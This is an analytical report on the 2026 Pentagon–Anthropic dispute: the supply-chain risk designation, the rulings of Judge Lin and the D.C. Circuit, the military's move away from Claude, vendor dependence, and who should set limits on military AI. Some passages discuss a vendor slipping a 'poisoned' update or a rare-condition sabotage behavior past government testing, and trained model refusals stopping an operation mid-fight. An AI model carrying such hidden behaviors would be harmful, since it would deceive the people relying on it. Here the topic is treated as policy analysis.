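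A replacement model also needs the customer's approval. The department and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his testimony alone would be weak evidence, but the government did not rebut it and changed its own account. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

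Anthropic does have a narrower power, because it trains the next model. The appeals court thought this was enough when it ruled on the parallel exclusion. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges relied on Anthropic's role in training and on the theoretical possibility of updates. The district judge answered much the same point by noting that many software suppliers could slip something into an update if they wanted to. Both courts have a point. The department's tests make sabotage harder, but a behavior that appears only under rare conditions might still get through. The same is true of models from OpenAI, Google or any other company.

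A static model also weakens a vendor's threat to withdraw. Anthropic could end a contract or refuse to supply the next Claude, but it had no technical means of disabling the copy already in use. The military would have kept a working model that slowly fell behind rival models. This would have created pressure, because the best model changes every few months, but the military would still have had time to find a replacement.

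### Removing Claude

Mathews (2026) reported that the department used Claude mainly through Palantir, so much of the work of removing it fell to a company outside the dispute. Hegseth set a six-month deadline on February 27, 2026, and a March 5 memo required every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

Early estimates suggested the deadline would be hard to meet. Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

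Saunders was interviewed for Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which reported that many people didn't want to switch. An IT contractor said the department's career technology staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. One official said colleagues were going back to Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude used to handle. Some users were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude, and developers stood to lose agents they had made. A chief information officer at another federal agency planned to delay the switch in the hope of a settlement. But a senior Pentagon official said developers should not rely on a single tool.

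The pace varied. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel had already said by March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. On September 10 Michael said that the whole move was about 90% complete, that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

On October 5, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, could not establish the reason for the delay. Several people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's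 timetable unless they were describing an earlier arrangement. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* obtained the same statement from the department.

Michael's latest answer was more qualified. Asked on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he told CNBC, "Not for sort of war activities". He also ruled out supply-chain work and the uses that Anthropic prohibits. The Pentagon may still be using Claude for other work.

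These seven months are the best evidence so far of how dependent the military is, and they support a moderate version of the premise. Replacing the model took much longer than installing one, and the military lost staff time and tools in the process, but it took less time than Saunders had expected. Michael says that Maven users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster, but he led the negotiations against Anthropic, so he has an interest in saying so. In March, a contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

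The measurement also has a large gap, because the department kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, and nobody found out how much a sudden loss would have disrupted its work. The department also ended the relationship itself, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition if it wanted another vendor. Anthropic kept its two red lines but lost the business, so it could veto its own participation but little else.

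The military may be able to replace a vendor faster in the future. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that, according to newer AI companies, the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or longer. Those three months cover only approval, and the Claude episode suggests that rebuilding workflows takes longer. It is also unclear whether officials saved the time by cutting paperwork or testing. If they cut testing, they made the department less dependent on any one vendor by weakening its main protection against a bad update.

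### Starlink and the position of allies

A supplier that runs a service itself can decide where a military uses it, as with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on Starlink for communications and flying drones within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that the coverage had not been active near Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on.

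Even in the corrected version, a private executive had a decisive say over an attack. Musk did not command the drones or choose their target, but a supplier that can grant or refuse service by place and time can choose which operations go ahead. His power to withhold service therefore also let him direct operations. Anthropic had no comparable power on the classified network. A vendor that hosted its model in its own data centers and could block particular users or requests would be much closer to Musk's position.

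Like Ukraine, US allies that buy military AI from American companies are foreign customers, and they share some of its problems. NATO bought Maven in 2025. According to the BBC report, some allies use the system to exchange intelligence with Washington. An ally that left Maven could therefore lose a way to exchange intelligence as well as the software.

An ally can lose a service through a decision by the vendor, the integrator or the US government. In March 2025, for example, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the American company Maxar supplied through a US government program. An ally whose version of Maven relied on Claude could similarly have lost the model because of a dispute it had no part in. The Pentagon could at least threaten Anthropic's other business, but most allies have no such leverage over an American company.

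Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on formats for data sources, restrictions, logs and human approvals, and let each country choose its own models. A country could then use a domestic model and still exchange results. This would reduce dependence on foreign models, but allies that share a platform like Maven would still depend on its supplier.

### Where the dependence goes

Buying from several vendors is the remedy the department has taken furthest, with its May agreements. In September Michael said that a military with only one model is stuck if that model falls behind its competitors, which is a reason to use several vendors that has nothing to do with the dispute.

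Extra vendors protect a military most when they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that three vendors each have a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of losing all three is 1 in 8,000. But if all three reach users through one integrator that has a 1% chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing everything rises to about 1%. A shared cloud provider would have the same effect.

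Palantir is in roughly that position. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the military already used Maven in every combatant command before the March order that made it a program of record. The order came to light less than three weeks after the department designated Anthropic a risk, and Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) linked the two events. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said its products would probably work with other language models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). The military can then change models while keeping Palantir, which makes the model vendors easier to replace and Palantir harder to replace.

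The new vendors may not be interchangeable either. Michael praises ChatGPT and Grok for different strengths and expects each to suit different missions. If staff build one kind of work around each model, the department could replace one large dependency with several smaller ones. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now supplies both Grok and Starlink, so a dispute with one company could threaten the department's access to both a model and a communications network.

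Open-weight models go further in some respects. Their developers publish the file of numbers that makes up the model, so a military can copy, retrain and run it without asking anyone. This helps less with withholding than with directing. The copy of Claude on the classified network was already beyond Anthropic's reach, but with an open-weight model the military could also train away refusals it disliked. It would still need staff who can do that safely, a developer to publish the next version, and chips. Nvidia, one of the eight companies, publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that most such models run on.

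As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose a control layer that the state owns. Commercial models would produce analysis in a common format, and the state's software would choose which model gets each task, apply the restrictions, send hard cases to a person and keep the logs. No model output could directly trigger an attack. If a vendor changed its terms, operators could send the work to another model or fall back on a slower method. Their test for such a system is whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes policy, withdraws or fails certification.

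This is the most promising remedy for the problems that the Claude removal exposed, because it deals with the workflows as well as the model. If a model's training leads it to refuse a task, the layer can only pass the task to another model that will do it. Someone also has to build and maintain the layer. Palantir's software already does much of what the layer would do, but paying Palantir to build the state's version would leave the department as dependent as before unless it owned the code and employed people who understood it. Forcing every model into a common format might also lose some of the best model's advantages.

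If the department owned its data centers, a cloud company could not suspend its computing power or raise the price. The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defense budget, according to MeriTalk, nearly as much as it requested for expanding drone production. The department would still buy processors from Nvidia or a competitor, but chips already delivered would keep working even if the seller refused the next order.

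Congress may not provide the money. The request is part of the same stalled $350 billion budget bill as the drone money. House appropriators called the plan to fund defense this way "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators want to move nearly $69 billion of the spending into the regular budget, but MeriTalk's list of priorities for the move includes missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions and doesn't mention the data centers. Even with the full $46 billion, the department would have to get its frontier models from the same few companies unless it also learned to train its own.

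## How a government can gain control over a vendor

A government that has to buy its frontier models from a few companies can still try to control those companies. In the sense of the third premise, it succeeds if officials can decide how the military uses a model even when the vendor objects.

The US government has five main ways to put pressure on a vendor. In rising order of force, it can:

1. buy the vendor's product, which gives the vendor revenue it would not want to lose;
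2. demand new contract terms, and end the contract if the vendor refuses;
3. exclude the vendor, so that agencies can't buy from it and contractors can't use its product in their government work;
4. press the vendor's other customers and suppliers to stop dealing with it;
5. compel the vendor to supply its product under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first.

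A vendor can resist every method except compulsion if it is willing to accept the consequences. The government used the other four methods in its dispute with Anthropic and also threatened compulsion.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

For about two years, the Department of Defense did not seem to mind Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. During that time, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the department had identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

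The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the same two red lines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording from December 4. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet run lethal autonomous weapons reliably. He also argued that Congress had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

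On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, extending the demand to all vendors.

Around this time an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), drawing on press reports that Anthropic filed in court, identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a challenge to the military's use of the model. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael has not pointed to any attempt to stop the use.

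Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

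At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

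Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws. Both let officials exclude a supplier only if this is necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress enacted the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2011 because it feared that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack through their components. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to agencies across the government.

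| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, directly or through contractors |
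| Main check before exclusion | Officials must tell Congress which less intrusive measures they considered | Officials must notify the supplier and hear its response, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Neither law lets the government shut a company out of the private economy. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, a contractor under the 2018 order may not use Claude to perform the covered contract but can generally keep using it for unrelated work. The boundary is unclear. For example, an accounting program that runs on Claude might or might not count as helping to perform a missile contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic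 completely to avoid having to decide such cases. Anthropic would then lose more business than the law requires.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under the 2011 law, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She suspended all three on March 26. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* reports that she called the government's theory "Orwellian". The department could still stop using Claude and switch to other vendors by lawful means.

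In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism.

Michael's memo gave Lin direct evidence of motive. He had written that the risk rose as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have protected Anthropic. When she asked the government's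 lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

She ruled for Anthropic on several other grounds. She read "adversary" in the 2011 law to mean someone who acts covertly, which excludes a company that argues openly over contract terms. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the designation, but the department did not disclose the factual basis for it or let the company respond beforehand. Given the chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the memo's mistaken claim that the company could disable Claude remotely.

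The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. It asked Judge Lin to assume he had not meant what he wrote. She refused and struck down the ban. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no part or had taken only interim steps.

Lin also reasoned that the Defense Production Act threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, so officials could hardly believe it was a saboteur. This is a good argument against the sabotage theory, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army. But a government can value a product and still find the terms of sale intolerable, which is closer to the explanation the appeals court accepted.

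### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. In April they declined to suspend it while the case went on. They did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, and they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas was more worried about future models. He said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If so, testing the current version of Claude could not resolve his concern.

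The outcome of the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the words "otherwise manipulate". Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Henderson dissented. Anthropic argued that the words cover only malicious acts, because they follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because this changes what the product does. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but called the manipulation a "certainty" as well as a risk.

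The majority thought this could be dangerous. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He relied on past refusals of government requests and on the dispute over the overseas operation. That evidence looks thin, because the refusals that Lin examined came from a commercial version of Claude at a civilian health agency, and Amodei had said that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The majority's stronger, more general point is that a commander can't know in advance every request that a trained model will refuse, and a refusal during an attack could get people killed.

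OpenAI's and Google's models would seem to meet the same definition as Anthropic's, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review points out that the definition could also cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. If nearly every supplier fits the definition, a supplier's main protection is that officials must find that excluding it is necessary and that no milder measure is available.

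The majority required little on that point either. It thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and that an ordinary termination of the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. But the exclusion also covered contractors that used Claude in their own work for the department, which ending Anthropic's contract might not have done. Lin had noted that ordinary procurement rules also provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the record contained no explanation of why these would not have worked.

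#### The skipped notice

The 2018 law required Hegseth to notify Anthropic and hear its response before deciding, unless an urgent security interest justified delaying those steps. He declared the matter urgent and acted first. According to Mondaq, the majority held that the department's failure to follow this procedure was a harmless error, and that prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards satisfied the Constitution.

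Lin had refused to excuse the procedural errors under the 2011 law. Much of the difference between the courts comes from what each thought the risk was. A hearing would have let Anthropic explain that it had no remote access, if that was what officials feared. It would have changed fewer facts if they feared refusals built in through training, since Anthropic already admitted to those, but it could still have led to a milder remedy, such as excluding Claude only from systems connected to weapons.

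The decision is also hard to reconcile with a ruling the D.C. Circuit made five weeks earlier, in August. The court found that the Pentagon had denied Hesai, a Chinese technology company, a proper chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". As Lin quotes that ruling, the judges said they could not presume that a response would have had no effect. They left the label in place but sent the case back to the Pentagon.

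#### Speech or contract terms

The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the two. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's critical essay in January 2026. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

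Lin interpreted the events of the same weeks as officials punishing a critic. We can't tell from the dates which interpretation is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and a final refusal. But the courts were reviewing different actions. A contract dispute could plausibly lead the department to remove a supplier from its own systems, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. On this point, both courts may be right about the actions they reviewed.

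#### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts like those listed before it. She wrote that Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly insisted on lawful restrictions would have to give in or "risk being designated a national security threat". Because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, she did not decide the free speech question.

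On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which quotes the petition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Foretek reported that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. That argument is hard to accept when lawyers are advising contractors in general about what the decision means for them.

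In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court can reverse such rulings, but give little indication of how often it turns down requests to review them. For now, both the exclusion under the 2018 law and Lin's permanent injunction against the broader measures remain in force.

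Michael has not softened his position. On November 20 he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This complaint goes well beyond the two red lines, but RedState, which welcomed the ruling, says Anthropic did permit weapons development.

### What Anthropic lost and what it kept

Anthropic lost its direct business with the department and its place in other contractors' military work. It told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

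These are mostly the company's own estimates, which it made to win a lawsuit. Lin's March order also limited the damage by stopping the widest measures after four weeks. Anthropic was still saying in September that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Yet Anthropic kept both red lines and most of its commercial business. In November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on the Nasdaq, the largest sum any company had raised this way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The listing shows that exclusion from military work was not enough to ruin Anthropic or make it give in. The exclusion may still have cost it billions, because a company growing this fast can lose that much and still attract investors.

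The government also remained interested in Anthropic's models. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Freedom Bunker reports that even Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May. Officials could exclude Claude because other companies' models could replace it within months. Mythos had fewer substitutes, at least at first, so Anthropic regained some bargaining power.

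#### The threat to other customers and suppliers

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the military as a customer. As written, it covered every company that does business with the armed forces, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic depends on companies like these for chips and rented computing power, so if they had all obeyed, it might have been unable to train new models or run existing ones.

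In court, the Justice Department described the government's power much more narrowly than most customers would have understood from Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said that contractors could use Claude outside their work for the Department of Defense, and that the designation under the 2011 law did not stop them from using it under a general license to write military software.

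Court orders can't completely remove this kind of pressure. Lin observed that the department could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly denying future contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. Such a company might never find out why it lost a bid, and would have trouble proving the reason if it did.

#### What compulsion could have achieved

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether he could. The government's case would have been strongest if it had asked only for the contractual restrictions to be removed from Claude Gov, which Anthropic already supplied. Anthropic could have answered that the regulations for such orders let a company turn down a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale, and that its usage policy is one of those terms. It could also have argued that a Claude trained not to refuse is a product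 it doesn't sell.

A government victory might have changed little at first. The military already had a working copy of Claude that Anthropic could neither see nor shut off, and the two red lines were contractual. Compelling Anthropic would have given the department permission to cross them, but it would not have removed the refusals that came from Claude's training or made the model reliable enough to control a weapon. Changing the model further would have required the company's researchers, who could have resigned or worked slowly, and this makes research harder to compel than the delivery of a finished product.

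### How rivals responded

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hours after the break between the department and Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, though people dispute how far the contract's wording limits the military. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks for "lawful operational use".

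If Hegseth's description was accurate, the other companies were willing to accept his terms before he punished Anthropic, so their acceptance doesn't show that the designation changed their behavior. Showing that would require a rival that had wanted a restriction and dropped it after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and the public record contains no clear case. Trade associations did tell Lin that their members worried about facing similar treatment without any findings or process.

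Many people in the industry objected to the designation even though their companies took the contracts. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, supported Anthropic in court, as did four technology trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) later criticized the appeals ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

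The government therefore gained a good deal of control over military AI even though it could not make Anthropic drop its red lines, because it could replace the company with others that had accepted the "lawful use" wording. Replacement works when several vendors have models of similar quality and at least one will agree to the government's terms. It would work less well if all the leading vendors held the same red line, or if one of them moved far ahead of the rest. Officials would then have more reason to try to compel a vendor.

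### China as the limiting case

In China, a company is much less able to refuse the state. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Communist Party has branches inside many private firms, and a state-backed fund holds 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Chinese courts answer to the Party, so a technology company could not expect a court to overrule the leadership on national security.

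Jack Ma's experience can be roughly compared with Anthropic's. In October 2020 Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, citing changes in the regulatory environment. The listing would have raised more money than any before it. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly defied the Pentagon, sued it twice, won one of the cases and completed a record listing while the exclusion was still in force.

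The Chinese government's control over companies is imperfect, because they can delay, hand over less than officials want or lobby for better terms. Outsiders also rarely learn about the demands that companies receive in private. Still, it would be very surprising if a Chinese AI developer announced two red lines for the army and kept its private customers and its access to computing power after the army objected.

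American vendors have more freedom because the state controls only some of the money, chips and customers they need, and because a judge can stop officials who try to control the rest. Hegseth's order of February 27 would have removed much of that freedom if companies had followed it literally. The order stood for 27 days before Judge Lin suspended it, and the government has since conceded that the order had no legal basis.

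## Who should set the limits on military AI

The government no longer defends Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but it still defends the complaint behind it. Hegseth and his under secretary, Emil Michael, object to a private company deciding what an elected government may do with a product it has bought. Anthropic replies that a company may choose what it sells and for which uses. Other critics want Congress to write the limits instead of either side.

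### The Department of Defense's case

The department starts from the fact that elected officials answer for the use of force. Voters can remove a president, but not a company's chief executive. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael argues that the president, Congress and the agencies should make new policy, and that no company should add to what Congress has passed. Compact reports that Hegseth said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military conducts itself.

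Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. He told Fortune (2026) that letting companies set limits beyond the law on such matters would amount to a "corporatocracy".

This shows who should command the armed forces, but not that a seller must agree to every use of its product. Officials who sign a contract that restricts use are exercising their authority, and voters can hold them responsible for it. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found 25 pages of prohibitions when he took over the AI portfolio, and he blamed Biden's officials for them. But Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025. The administration was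 entitled to change its mind and seek new terms, but the original agreement was hardly undemocratic.

The department also argues that the law already binds it. Michael cites surveillance laws and the department's own rules on autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. He offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but would not promise a company that the military would give up a way of defending itself. Anthropic said the offer came with legal wording that would have let the department ignore the safeguards.

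The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which, as Rosen notes, is internal policy and not a statute. The Pentagon can therefore rewrite them, though slowly. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues ask who gets to interpret the law when a company and the military disagree about it. At an April 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, a senator pressed Hegseth to confirm that a human would always be in the loop for lethal targeting. He said that humans make the decisions. When the chairman suggested that his answer was yes, Hegseth replied, "The answer is we follow the law", which won't reassure anyone who thinks the law allows too much.

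The department's strongest premise is that a supplier must not be able to halt an operation. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael said on a podcast he had worried about a guardrail or refusal stopping the software in the middle of a fight. He described two scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base at night, and only an AI-controlled laser can react in time. In the other, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic granted an exception for the drones and, for the missiles, proposed the real-time calls he also described in court. Anthropic called this "patently false", and Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

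Whoever is right about the meeting, Michael can't foresee every exception that a department of three million people will need. A broad ban will sometimes forbid something its author would have allowed, and there may be no time to ask for an exception.

This is a good reason to buy from another company. It is a weaker objection to the restrictions Anthropic actually had, because the company had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the classified network. An officer under missile attack could have used Claude first and dealt with any contract dispute later. Trained refusals are more dangerous, but every leading developer's models have some.

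The department may also have accepted a greater risk of interruption from OpenAI. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, examines that agreement in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical controls around its model, and can update the filters that monitor use. The published part of the contract doesn't settle who would prevail if one of those filters blocked a lawful request.

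### Anthropic's case

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei first argues that a private company can choose what to sell and that the department can use another contractor. Tillipman agrees that such restrictions are ordinary. When an agency buys commercial software on commercial terms, it starts with the vendor's usage policy and has to negotiate for anything broader. The 2025 agreements were other transaction agreements, so their terms were whatever the parties accepted.

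Michael agrees with more of this than his rhetoric suggests. He said on the All-In podcast that companies that don't want the military to use their products for war shouldn't sell to it. So both men think a company may stay out of military work, but they disagree about whether it may sell to the military while prohibiting a few uses.

Amodei thought his offer was generous, since it covered 98 or 99% of the uses the department wanted. But a military planner might prefer no sale to a partial one, because staff build their work around the product and may then need an excluded use in an emergency. Amodei says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, nobody in the field had run into the two exceptions, but this is weak evidence because the company couldn't see how the military used its model. Still, Michael's complaint to senators in May was mostly about future plans. According to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly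 Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, Michael called the department's use of AI "very nascent" and listed work it wanted to expand into, such as battlefield management and intercepting drones.

Anthropic also argues that it knows where its product is unreliable. Amodei worries that a fully autonomous weapon running on today's models would shoot civilians or friendly troops. A source close to the company described this as a product safety judgment, not an accusation against the Pentagon, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

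A developer probably knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and is better placed to estimate the error rate. But whether that rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. A weapon that picks the wrong target one time in 20 would be appalling on a city street, but might be much better than nothing for a base that will be hit in 90 seconds. Anthropic's expertise gives it good grounds to warn the military, and to refuse to sell something it believes will kill the wrong people. The commander knows what will happen without the weapon, though, so Anthropic's expertise doesn't make it the best judge of every risk.

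The reliability argument also doesn't support the other red line. Amodei wants to prohibit using Claude to analyze Americans' personal records because it would probably do this well.

On surveillance, Amodei (2026) argues in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a profile of any person's life, and can do this for the whole population. Michael replied that AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but AI companies, unlike the government, can't arrest people.

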